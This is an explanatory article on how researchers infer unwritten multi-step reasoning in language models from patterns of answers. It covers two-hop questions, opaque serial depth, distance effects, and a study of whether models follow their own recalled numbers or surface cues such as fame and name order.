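# Behavioural signatures of latent multi-step reasoning in language models

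## What does it mean for a model to reason without writing its steps?

The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps to answer. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. A language model can write out both steps before it answers. Some models can also reply "radon" straight away, with 86 appearing in neither the question nor the reply. Latent reasoning is intermediate work that a model does internally without writing it out. Researchers who study its behavioural signatures try to determine how far a model's pattern of right and wrong answers can show that this work took place.

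Unwritten reasoning matters to people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning. If a model can take several steps internally, the step a monitor most needs to see may never appear in the text.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network made of a stack of layers (also called blocks). The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then revises the list at every position in the text, and these revised lists are called hidden states. Within a layer, a component called attention updates each position using information from the hidden states at earlier positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the state at each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last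 position into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from bottom to top, and it produces one output token. For a longer reply, the software adds the new token to the input and runs the model again. In an ordinary transformer, only that token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Later positions can still use the hidden states of earlier ones, but each layer receives only what the layer below it produced. Before it outputs a token, the model must therefore finish any unwritten reasoning in one upward trip through the layers.

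### Answering with and without a chain of thought

The Tesla question has two hops. A hop is one fact lookup in a chain where each lookup needs the result of the one before. The bridge entity is the unstated intermediate answer that links two hops. Here it is the number 86, though in many test questions it is a person or a place.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad, where the model writes down an intermediate result and starts the next step from there because it can get only so far in a single step of computation. Once the model has written "86", it has only one lookup left to do.

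To find out what a model can do without the scratchpad, researchers use a no-CoT condition, in which the model must answer without writing any reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, compare answers with and without written reasoning, using invented facts. Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model must name the city where Russ's spouse was born. A correct reply mentions Hay before Showing when the model is told to answer step by step, but is the single word "Showing" when the model is told to write nothing before or after the answer.

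Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, use a different method to keep the model from writing out its steps. Their prompts are in English and contain a condition, such as whether 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, followed by an unrelated task. The model must respond to the task in another language, such as German, if the condition holds, and in English if the reverse holds. The start of the reply already shows the model's choice of language, so the model has to add and compare before it writes anything.

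These sums appear in the prompt, but Tesla's age does not. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) classes latent multi-hop reasoning as closed-book question answering, in which the model must supply the facts from its training, unlike open-book tasks, which provide documents to search. Closed-book questions add a source of error, because a model may fail if it never learned how old Tesla was.

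A model can write down some reasoning steps and take others internally. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that if each written step covers two hops instead of one, a chain of thought of the same length can in principle reach double the depth. A long written explanation can therefore still leave steps out, and the no-CoT condition is a way to study the unwritten steps by themselves.

### Chains and comparisons

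Most of the evidence on latent reasoning comes from questions of two shapes. In a chain, like the Tesla question, step two needs the result of step one. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, use the example of Barack, whose wife is Michelle, who was born in 1964. From the two facts it follows that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They write the general rule as

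(*h*, *r*₁, *b*) and (*b*, *r*₂, *t*) imply (*h*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *t*),

where *h* is the head entity (Barack), *b* the bridge (Michelle), *t* the tail (1964), and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the relations "wife" and "born in". The bridge occurs in both premises and drops out of the conclusion. A model that answers directly never has to name it.

A comparison task requires recalling two values and deciding which is larger, older or earlier. To answer "Which has the higher atomic number, radon or radium?", a model must recall 86 and 88 and then compare them. Wang and colleagues write the premises as (*e*₁, *a*, *v*₁) and (*e*₂, *a*, *v*₂), where each premise gives an entity, the shared attribute and its value. The two recalls can run in parallel because neither depends on the other, but the decision depends on both. The task is therefore still multi-step, with a recall stage and a decision stage, and neither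 number appears in the question or the answer.

Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that transformers store each fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. A chain would then work only if the model stores the first fact in earlier layers than the second. Suppose a model stores Tesla's age around layer 20 and the table of elements around layer 10. By the time 86 is available, the computation has already passed the layers that could have turned it into radon. If models spread facts evenly across layers, the order would be right about half the time, so wrong ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound, since a model may store some facts in more than one place. A comparison avoids this problem because both recalls can use the same layers.

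Wang and colleagues found both arrangements in small eight-layer transformers that they trained from scratch on invented facts. They swapped individual hidden states between runs and recorded which swaps changed the output. For chains, the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity, which was present by layer 5, and the upper layers used it to look up the tail. For comparisons, the lower layers retrieved the two values at separate positions and the upper layers compared them. The researchers kept training long after the models had fitted the data. The result shows that a transformer can learn these two layouts, but not whether a large commercial model uses either of them.

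### Models built to feed hidden states back

"Latent reasoning" also refers to reasoning in models with a different design. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes methods of latent chain of thought, which replace the written intermediate steps with continuous hidden representations. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs that come up often. Coconut feeds the model's hidden state straight back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would have a token. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers to the hidden state several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

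One way to see how far these designs depart from an ordinary model is to count the steps each can take out of sight. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, supplies the measure. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of sequential computation a model can do between interpretable outputs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate it for a standard transformer as roughly

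*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up, where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the number of values in each hidden state and *S* the length of the input in tokens. Doubling the layers doubles the depth. Doubling the width adds only four operations per layer.

When a model reasons in ordinary text, its longest hidden chain of computation is only as deep as one forward pass, however long the reply runs, because each written token breaks the chain. In Coconut, the chain's depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of latent steps, and in a looped transformer it is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. Training an ordinary model to skip written steps and do more in each pass doesn't change this depth, so the model still counts as ordinary by this measure.

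Looped models differ from ordinary ones by degree. Sheffield and colleagues note that a 60-layer stack run twice can have about the same depth as a 120-layer stack run once. According to Hashim, *The Information* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had built its Astra model with looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Fortune (2026) reports that he and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping.

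Looping could also change which questions are hard. Running the same layers again gives a model another chance to use a fact stored too low in the stack, and Wang and colleagues found that sharing parameters across layers improved their models' performance on chains of unfamiliar facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes looping to fix failures on two-hop questions. The discussion below is mainly about ordinary transformers, where all the hidden steps must fit into a fixed stack of layers.

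### What one right answer leaves open

Suppose a model in the no-CoT condition replies "radon" to the Tesla question. Several processes could have produced that word:

- The model recalled 86 and then looked up element 86.
- It had met the pairing in its training text and reproduced it. The Tesla question has itself appeared in published writing about latent reasoning, so a model trained since then could have read it.
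- It followed a surface cue in the wording. A mention of death might, say, favour radioactive elements, with Tesla's age playing no part.
- It guessed. There are only 118 elements to choose from.

A wrong answer is just as ambiguous. The model may not know Tesla's age, may not know the element, or may know both and fail to combine them. The identification problem is that one answer, right or wrong, cannot show which process produced it. Comparative psychologists have long had the same problem with animals. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call it a many-to-one mapping problem, since many cognitive processes can generate any one behaviour. They favour tests that look for characteristic errors, biases and other patterns over tests that score success.

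A behavioural signature is a pattern across many answers that we would expect from one internal process but not from its rivals. Suppose a model answers "radon" when asked which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, which was 86. If the question is changed to ask about the mathematician Leonhard Euler, who died at 76, a model that takes the steps should switch to osmium, element 76. It should do equally well with anyone else whose age at death it knows, provided it also knows the element. A model that relies on memorised pairings should succeed only with people whom its training text paired with an element, and a model that relies on a cue favouring radon should keep answering radon. Mistakes can also be evidence. A model that takes the steps but wrongly recalls Tesla's age as 87 should answer francium, element 87, whereas guessing would not favour francium.

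Collecting more answers helps only if the questions are ones for which the rival processes would produce different answers. Ten correct answers in a row on comparisons with two options make guessing very unlikely, since a guesser would manage this only once in 1,024 attempts. But they are not evidence against memorisation if the training text contained all ten pairings, because a memorising model would give the same answers. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends working this out when designing a test, by specifying the capacity and the signatures that should appear under controlled changes such as variations in difficulty.

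In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one model answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly early in training, but at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions, even though it had learned the facts they combined. After about fifty times as much training, it answered nearly all the new questions correctly. Accuracy on the training questions alone would not have shown this improvement. Tracing the hidden states suggested that the early model had mostly tied each question directly to its answer, while the later one went through the bridge entity.

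*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that testing outputs alone is insufficient, because very different internal processes can produce identical behaviour, and it calls for comparing the internals too. The objection holds whenever another process would produce the same pattern. A behavioural signature can rule out only processes that would produce a different pattern, so its value depends on how carefully researchers have worked out what a shortcut would do.

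Hagendorff and Fabi ran into this problem when they made their arithmetic items harder by using larger and larger numbers. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% correct and declined by 5.9% as the numbers grew, which they took as a sign that the model could handle the difficulty. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8% and declined by 9.9%, and they suspected it of using shortcuts. They interpreted two fairly similar curves in opposite ways, and they acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell when a model switches to heuristics. The design of the items makes the two interpretations even harder to separate, because each item asked whether a sum equalled a stated wrong result that was always about 20% too high or too low. A rough estimate would have been enough to reject that result, however large the numbers became.

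## Why would accuracy fall as the compared values get closer?

A rough estimate is enough to tell two distant values apart, but not two close ones. If a model compares two values by recalling them imperfectly, it should make more mistakes when they are close. This fall in accuracy or confidence as the difference between the values shrinks is called the distance effect. Psychologists found it in people decades before anyone looked for it in language models.

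### Distance effects in people

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how educated adults decide which of two digits is larger. They might compare digits as they compare lengths or weights, recall a stored answer for each pair, or count the steps from one number to the other. Adults almost never get such questions wrong, so the researchers measured how long they took to answer. According to *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang, 2022), women studying at Stanford University took longer to choose the larger of two digits between 1 and 9, and made slightly more errors, when the digits were close in value.

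Moyer and Landauer suggested that people take longer to compare close numbers because they convert numerals into "analogue magnitudes" and compare those much as they would compare two lines or two sounds. If people looked up stored answers instead, 5 and 6 should take no longer than 2 and 9, and if they counted the steps between the numbers, distant pairs would be slower. Algom, Dekel and Pansky (1996), who quote Moyer and Landauer's suggestion, varied both the value and the printed size of numerals, and concluded that people do not have to form a magnitude whenever they see a numeral. The distance effect is therefore evidence about how people compare numbers, but not about how they process numerals in general.

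People in these experiments could see both digits, whereas a model asked who was born first has to supply the birth years itself. Studies of remembered sizes are a closer parallel. Holyoak describes an experiment in which people took less time to decide that a horse is bigger than a roach than to decide that a horse is bigger than a sheep. They saw only the names, so the sizes had to come from memory. Later work with artificial materials found that decision time depended on the difference in magnitude, not just on how many ranks separated the two objects.

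### The mental number line

The usual explanation is a mental number line, an internal scale on which every number has a position. To compare two numbers, a person finds both positions and picks the one further along. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) lists three effects that support this explanation. People compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2 (the distance effect), and 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9, although the gap is the same (the size effect). They also respond faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller increases (the ratio effect).

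A logarithmic scale would produce a size effect because it places large numbers closer together than small ones. The natural logarithms of 1 and 2 differ by 0.69, but those of 8 and 9 differ by only 0.12. Evenly spaced, equally clear positions would not produce this effect.

Other scales fit the data too. Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, describes two models of how people represent quantities such as the number of dots in a display, one with logarithmic spacing and constant noise, and the other with even spacing and noise that grows in proportion to the number. The two models make almost identical predictions for comparisons, because in both, accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. A ratio effect alone is therefore not enough to show which scale is being used. With small numbers, even ratio and distance are hard to separate. Shultz and colleagues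 calculate a correlation of −0.84 between the distance and the smaller-to-larger ratio across the pairs of digits from 1 to 9.

### From noisy recall to a predicted curve

Suppose a model must say which of two people was born later. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be their true birth years, with *v*₂ the later one, so that the gap is *g* = *v*₂ − *v*₁. The model recalls each year with some error:

*x*₁ = *v*₁ + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *v*₂ + *e*₂.

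Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the recalled years, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero. Their standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, measure the errors' typical size. The model names the person with the later recalled year, so it is right whenever *x*₂ − *x*₁ is positive.

That difference equals the true gap plus *e*₂ − *e*₁. The variances of independent errors add, even when one error is subtracted from the other, so *x*₂ − *x*₁ follows a normal distribution with mean *g* and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The probability that it is above zero is

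P(correct) = Φ(*g* / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ(*z*) approaches 1 as *z* grows.

If the model recalls each year with an error of 5 years, the denominator is √50, or about 7.07. At a gap of 1 year, the formula gives Φ(0.14), or about 56% correct, which is close to chance. Predicted accuracy rises steeply to 76% at 5 years and 92% at 10 years, then levels off, reaching 99.8% at 20 years.

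A person who sees the same pair twice may recall slightly different values each time. But a deterministic language model given the same input repeats the same computation exactly, as Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. For such a model, the errors in the formula must vary from question to question. Of 100 pairs of people born a year apart, it would get about 56 right and 44 wrong, and it would get the same 44 wrong if asked again.

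Kumaran and colleagues created the variation they needed by making many images with the same strength of evidence but different irrelevant details. The equivalent for birth years is to use many pairs of people at each gap. A hundred pairs per gap would leave a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 56% accuracy from guessing.

The formula is a simplification, and some of its assumptions affect how to read a curve:

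- **Unequal errors.** The less familiar person matters most. With errors of 1 year and 10 years, accuracy at a gap of 5 years is 69%, and perfect recall of the better-known person would hardly improve it.
- **Shared errors.** If a model places two contemporaries five years too late, their order does not change. Errors that move together partly cancel, so the model does better than the formula predicts.
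- **Noise in the comparison.** People show a distance effect even with both digits in front of them, so some of the noise can arise after recall. One check is to print both birth years in the question. If the effect disappears, recall was the likely source.

The right measure of the gap also depends on the attribute. For birth years, a fixed error in years is a reasonable guess, since the calendar's starting point is arbitrary and the ratio of 1903 to 1900 means nothing. For river lengths or populations, errors probably grow with the value. Suppose a model's recall of river lengths is off by 10%. The formula then gives 75% accuracy for rivers of 1,000 and 1,100 km, but only 55% for rivers of 6,000 and 6,100 km, although both pairs are 100 km apart. It gives 75% again for rivers of 6,000 and 6,600 km, because the ratio is again 1.1. Sorting these questions by difference in kilometres would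 therefore mix easy and hard ones.

### What other processes would produce

If a model has instead memorised the answers to 80% of the pairs and guesses the rest, it will be right 90% of the time whether the people were born 1 year apart or 20, provided the memorised pairs cover close and distant birth years equally well. Pure guessing would be right 50% of the time at every gap.

Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, note that popularity often goes with magnitude, as with Mount Everest, which people remember because it is the tallest peak. A model that always named the more famous of two cities as the more populous would probably do better at larger gaps, since a city with ten times the population is usually also more famous. If fame is unrelated to who was born later, the same habit would leave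 accuracy on birth years near 50% at every gap. Fame can therefore explain why accuracy rises with the gap only where a larger gap makes the more famous item more likely to have the larger value.

There is also a process that makes close pairs easier. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, consider someone who learns that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe. Comparing Leo with Max takes one of these statements, but comparing Leo with Zoe takes all three. In their model the reasoner has a limited number of steps, *K*, and guesses if the chain needs more. If *L* is the number of steps needed, then

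P(correct) = ½ + ½ P(*L* ≤ *K*).

Distant pairs need longer chains on average, so accuracy falls with distance, measured here in places along the order.

Russin and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the distance between items in one task and fell with it in another, in the same 40 people. The participants first learned an ordering of seven items through feedback. When tested on those items from memory, they were more accurate on distant pairs. When they saw new items with the relations between neighbours displayed, they were slower and less accurate on distant pairs. Most of the language models tested showed the same reversal. Lower accuracy on distant pairs is therefore no evidence that a model skipped the intermediate steps. The model may have followed a chain of relations, which takes more steps than comparing two stored values.

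Any real model will also make some errors that have nothing to do with the gap. It may misread a name, or favour whichever option comes first. Psychologists allow for this with a lapse rate, λ, the share of questions on which the answer does not depend on the recalled values. If half of those answers are right by luck, the prediction becomes

P(correct) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) Φ(*g* / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

With a lapse rate of 10%, accuracy levels off at 95% instead of 100%. Ignoring lapses can badly distort an estimate of recall. A researcher who saw 95% correct at a gap of 20 years, and attributed every mistake to poor recall, would infer errors of nearly 9 years per person when the true figure was 5. A preference for the first option counts as a lapse only if the correct answer comes first half the time. This is one reason to ask every question in both orders, as Lehmann and colleagues do.

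| Process | Accuracy as the gap grows | Birth years 1, 5 and 20 years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling two noisy values and comparing them | Rises towards 100% | 56%, 76%, 99.8% with errors of 5 years each |
| The same, with a 10% lapse rate | Rises towards 95% | 55%, 73%, 95% |
| Memorised list of answers | Flat | 90% throughout, if the list covers 80% of pairs and the model guesses the rest |
| Pure guessing | Flat | 50% throughout |
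| Fame cue | Rises only where fame tracks the gap | About 50% throughout, if fame is unrelated to birth year |
| Following a chain of known relations | Falls | Best for people next to each other in the order |

### True gaps and believed gaps

So far, the gap has been the difference between the true values, but a model can only compare the values it has. Suppose two composers were born in 1900 and 1903, and a model asked for each birth year separately gives 1906 for the first and 1902 for the second. The true gap is 3 years. The believed gap, the difference between the values the model states, is 4 years in the opposite direction. If the model recalls both years and compares them, it should wrongly say that the first composer was born later.

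Questions where the model states the values for two composers in the wrong order are especially informative. Recalling and comparing those values should produce the wrong composer, while a memorised list of correct answers would give the right one. The gap between the stated values, including its direction, is therefore a sharper test than the gap between the true values, which predicts only how often errors should occur and would not distinguish this answer from any other error on a close pair.

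Lehmann and colleagues studied this kind of comparison. They asked each model for each entity's number in three wordings and kept its most confident answer. Separately, they asked which of two entities had the higher or lower value, using six wordings and both orders of the names. They measured internal consistency as the share of these choices that matched the order of the model's own numbers, and it was often low in the models they tested.

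Even a model that always recalls and compares would not score 100% on this measure, because it may recall a slightly different number each time. Lehmann and colleagues found that different prompts sometimes drew out different values. Suppose that a model's stable belief about each birth year is off by about 5 years, and that each recall adds another year of variation. The model recalls two values to answer the researcher's two questions and two more to make the comparison, so the stated gap and the gap it actually uses will differ by about √4, or 2, years. Its choice should then match its stated order roughly 69% of the time when the stated gap is 1 year, and 99% of the time when it is 5 years. When the true gap is 5 years, the same model would be right only about 76% of the time, because its stable beliefs are still off by about 5 years each.

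The questions about values have to be asked in separate conversations. Otherwise the model can read its own numbers from the text, and the test no longer measures what it can do without chain of thought. Separate conversations don't rule out every shortcut. If a model overestimates the populations of famous cities, its stated numbers will have the same bias, and its choices may agree with them for that reason.

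### The ceiling problem

As recall improves, the accuracy curve gets steeper near zero and flattens out sooner. With an error of 1 year for each person, accuracy is 76% at a gap of 1 year, 92% at 2 years and above 99.9% at 5 years. A researcher would need about 5,000 questions at a 5-year gap to expect a single error. If all the gaps in a test were 5 years or more, accuracy would be near-perfect at every gap, just as it would be if the model had memorised the answer to every question. A strong model that shows no distance effect may therefore still be recalling two values and comparing them.

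One remedy is to make the gaps tiny, for instance by asking which of two people born in the same year was born in the earlier month. Another is to ask about less famous people, whose dates the model recalls less reliably. However, the model may have no information about some of them, and its guesses will lower accuracy at every gap.

The other remedy is to measure confidence, much as Moyer and Landauer measured time. Response time is not useful here, because a model runs through the same layers for an easy question as for a hard one. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, asked models which of two numbers was larger and used the difference between two logits in place of response time. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Cacioli also decided in advance that accuracy of 99% or higher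 would make the planned measure of discrimination uninformative.

A logit difference of 4 between two answers corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the preferred one, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. The model picks the same answer either way, so its confidence can fall as the gap shrinks while its accuracy stays at 100%.

Accuracy can fall as the values get closer even without any noise. Shultz and colleagues trained small networks to compare digits, and the networks learned to subtract one input from the other and pass the result through an S-shaped curve. The output was therefore weaker for close digits, even when it favoured the right one. A further stage accumulated the output until one side was clearly ahead, which took more cycles when the digits were close.

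If confidence reflects the difference between the two recalled years, it should rise with the true gap on right answers and fall with it on wrong ones, wherever the model still makes some errors. In the earlier example, with recall errors of 5 years each, the average recalled difference on right answers rises from about 6 years at a true gap of 1 to about 20 years at a true gap of 20. On wrong answers it falls from 5.3 years to 2.1, because errors large enough to reverse a widely separated pair usually exceed the gap only slightly.

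Kumaran and colleagues call this pattern the folded X, and they found it in the logit differences of a model judging simple images. They treat it as stronger evidence than a general link between confidence and accuracy, which a preference based on irrelevant cues could also produce. The test needs wrong answers, though, and a model with near-perfect accuracy gives almost none. That leaves only the slope of its confidence on correct answers, which a fame cue could also produce.

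## Do language models err more on close values when they must recall them?

A distance effect, in which a model makes more errors when comparing closer values, is evidence about how the model represents numbers if the values are printed in the prompt. The effect is relevant to whether the model took several steps without writing them down only if it had to recall the values, such as the lengths of two rivers.

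### Numbers printed in the prompt

In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah and colleagues looked for the distance effect in models' hidden states, without asking the models to compare numbers. They gave six small models, including BERT and GPT-2, the numbers from 1 to 9 as digits and as words, and measured how similar the hidden states were for each pair of numbers. They assumed that numbers with more similar hidden states are harder to tell apart.

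The similarity between two numbers' hidden states fell almost linearly with the distance between the numbers, with an average R² of 0.95. Each fit used only eight points, each the mean of all pairs at one distance, so individual pairs follow the line less closely than R² suggests. The fit was best in the first layer, at 0.963, and worst in the twelfth, at 0.914. Close numbers therefore have similar hidden states before the model has done much processing, and the pattern doesn't require a chain of internal steps.

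Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 to compare numbers. When the numbers were printed in the question, GPT-3's confidence was so high that no effect could show. They made the task harder by telling it that x was one number and y another, then asking whether x was less than y. Confidence, measured as the probability of the right answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then rose with the gap between the numbers. Mixed units also make printed quantities hard to compare. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports lower accuracy when two lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m are nearly equal.

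### Animals, months and letters

Shaki and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on facts that were not in the prompt. They asked it to compare the sizes of an ant, a rat, a goose, a wolf, a donkey, a bear and a whale, chosen because people's size ratings placed them at roughly even steps. GPT-3's confidence rose as the animals got further apart in size order. Two other sets of animals gave similar results.

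GPT-3 was more certain about neighbouring months of the year than distant ones, which reverses the distance effect. For letters of the alphabet there was no distance effect. Shaki and colleagues concluded that the effect seems to appear when the model compares sizes but not when it compares positions in a sequence. The effect may reverse for months because a model learns them mainly as a recited list and has to follow more links to compare distant ones, but the GPT-3 experiment did not test this.

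The animal result also rests on less evidence than its statistics suggest, because seven animals make only 21 pairs. Shaki and colleagues asked about each pair in 240 ways, and their test treated the 5,040 answers as separate observations. Rewording a question about a wolf and a bear adds little evidence about other animals, and only one pair, the ant and the whale, was six places apart.

A model can also recall both values correctly but fail to compare them. In a 2023 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, the models could recall people's birth months almost perfectly, but did poorly at ranking or subtracting two people's months unless they used a chain of thought in both training and testing.

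### Comparing a model's choices with its own numbers

Lehmann and colleagues could tell missing knowledge from failed comparisons because they asked each model for the values as well. They used ten attributes:

- the atomic numbers of elements
- the heights of buildings
- the populations of cities
- the populations of countries
- the elevations of mountains
- the heat ratings of peppers
- the social media followings of people
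- the lengths of rivers
- the capacities of stadiums
- the enrolments of universities

For each attribute, the researchers used up to 1,000 of the most viewed entities in Wikidata, an online database, though there were only 118 elements and 45 peppers. To get both close and distant pairs, they sorted the entities by value, split the list in half and paired every entity with one random entity from each half.

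Six wordings and two orders made 12 prompts per pair. The ten models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers turned off any reasoning mode and told the models to reply with a name only, which makes this a no-CoT condition. Besides internal consistency, the share of choices that match the order of the model's own stated numbers, they used two measures:

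- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of the model's choices that match the true order.
- **Numerical accuracy** is the share of comparisons for which the stated numbers are in the true order.

A model can correctly choose the larger of two values even when the choice contradicts the values it states. When asked for lengths, Qwen3-32B gave 120 km for the river Breg and 76 km for the Krka, which are really 49 km and 73 km long. If it then names the Krka as the longer river, its choice is correct but contradicts its stated lengths, which wrongly make the Breg longer.

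Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy throughout, so the models would have chosen better by following their own numbers. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models, yet they did worse when asked to choose. Differences in knowledge therefore cannot explain why the larger models made better choices.

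Some details of the method could exaggerate the contradictions. When a model's reply contained several valid numbers, the software kept the one closest to the truth, which favours numerical accuracy. For cities, the numerical questions asked for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparisons asked only which city had the larger population, so a model could answer both correctly and still count as inconsistent. This difference in wording affects only one of the ten attributes, so it cannot account for the overall result.

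### Fame, order and association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that could have influenced the models' choices if the models were not following their numbers. Fame is how often people view pages about an entity. Order is which name comes first in the question. Association is whether an entity's name is closer to words such as "longest" than to words such as "shortest" in a set of word vectors, which place words used in similar contexts near each other.

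These cues often point to the right answer. The more famous of two countries had the larger population in 68% of pairs. But the more famous of two elements had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because familiar elements such as carbon and oxygen are light.

To separate the cues from knowledge, the researchers gave each comparison four yes-or-no labels:

- Is the larger entity also the more famous one?
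- Does it come first in the question?
- Does association favour it?
- Are the model's own numbers in the right order?

The four labels have 16 possible combinations, and the researchers kept the same number of comparisons from each so that no label could serve as a proxy for another. This discarded most of the data. For Llama3-8B on countries, only 96 of 4,699 comparisons remained, one for each combination in each of the six wordings.

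They then calculated a risk ratio for each label:

RR = P(correct when the label is "yes") / P(correct when the label is "no").

A ratio of 1 means the label makes no difference. For name order, they reported the effect in whichever direction gave a ratio above 1, because some models choose the second name more often.

The order of the entities was the strongest cue in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. A model would have a ratio of 2 if, for example, it were right 80% of the time with the larger entity in its preferred position and 40% of the time otherwise. Fame had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25, and association about 1.05 to 1.15. The ratio for having the numbers in the right order grew with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest models. Comparing ratios across models is risky because a gain of 20 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.5 from a base of 40% but only 1.33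 from a base of 60%.

Every pair appeared in both orders, so a fixed preference for one position acts as a lapse and cannot create a distance effect, but fame can.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each model's choices from the cues alone. They used a logistic regression, a formula that turns the two cues, fame and association, into a probability that the model will pick the first name. The regression could also learn a model's preference for one position. Its average accuracy ranged from 59% to 70% across the ten models. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did, but for the larger models the numbers were more accurate.

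This predictor can be accurate even if a model did not use the cues. On elements, it predicted 75% of Qwen3-32B's choices, but it would do about as well for a model that knew every atomic number, because the less famous element has the higher atomic number in 76% of pairs.

The researchers then sorted every choice by whether it agreed with the model's numbers, the cue predictor, both or neither.

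| The choice agrees with | Interpretation by Lehmann and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers only | The model used its numerical knowledge | High accuracy; more common in larger models |
| Both | Either explanation is possible | Almost always correct |
| The cues only | The model used surface cues | Low accuracy; more common in the smallest models |
| Neither | Noise or some other cue | Rare, except in the smallest model |

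For the choices that agreed with both, Lehmann and colleagues swapped the two names and asked again. In almost every model, about 30% of these choices stayed the same, although the predictor now predicted the opposite answer. They conclude that the model was relying on its numbers. The swap rules out name order as the reason for the choice, but it leaves fame and association unchanged, so a model that chose by fame would also have kept its answer.

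### Wider believed gaps and consistent choices

The result closest to a distance effect comes from the questions on which a model's stated values and the cue predictor pointed to different entities. Lehmann and colleagues compared the choices that matched the stated values with those that matched the cues. They measured the believed gap between the two values on a logarithmic scale, so it reflects their ratio.

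To express the difference between the two groups of choices, they used Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean gap when the choice follows the numbers − mean gap when it follows the cues) / typical spread within a group.

The value was about 0.04 for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.79 for models with 32 billion. If the gaps in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a random choice that followed the numbers would have a wider gap than a random choice that followed the cues about 51% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 71% at 32 billion. The true gaps were also wider when choices followed the numbers. When choices followed the cues, the stated numbers tended to be less accurate and to vary more between wordings, especially in the largest models.

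Noisy recall would produce this pattern, since a model's choices will contradict the order of its stated values mainly when those values are close or its recall is unreliable. Some of those contradictions will agree with the cues by chance and will be classified as following them. In the smallest models, the stated values barely affect the choice, so the gap between them has little effect.

Lehmann and colleagues favour a different explanation: larger models choose between strategies and rely on their recalled numbers when those are more dependable. Noise in recall alone would not explain why the order of the names matters so much. But a model could also show this order effect without switching strategies. If it adds a constant preference for the first name to the difference between two recalled values, the preference will determine its answer for close pairs, and the values will determine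 it for distant ones. The effect sizes fit all of these accounts.

The researchers call the analysis descriptive and do not claim that wider gaps cause models to use their numbers. The analysis also excludes every question on which the numbers and cues agreed, so it cannot replace a curve of accuracy against the gap. They sampled both near ties and wide gaps, but neither the paper nor its appendices report accuracy by gap size.

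### What written reasoning changes

Lehmann and colleagues let three Qwen3 models reason in writing for up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost as much. In the two larger models, the effects of fame, order and association became negligible in the balanced comparisons.

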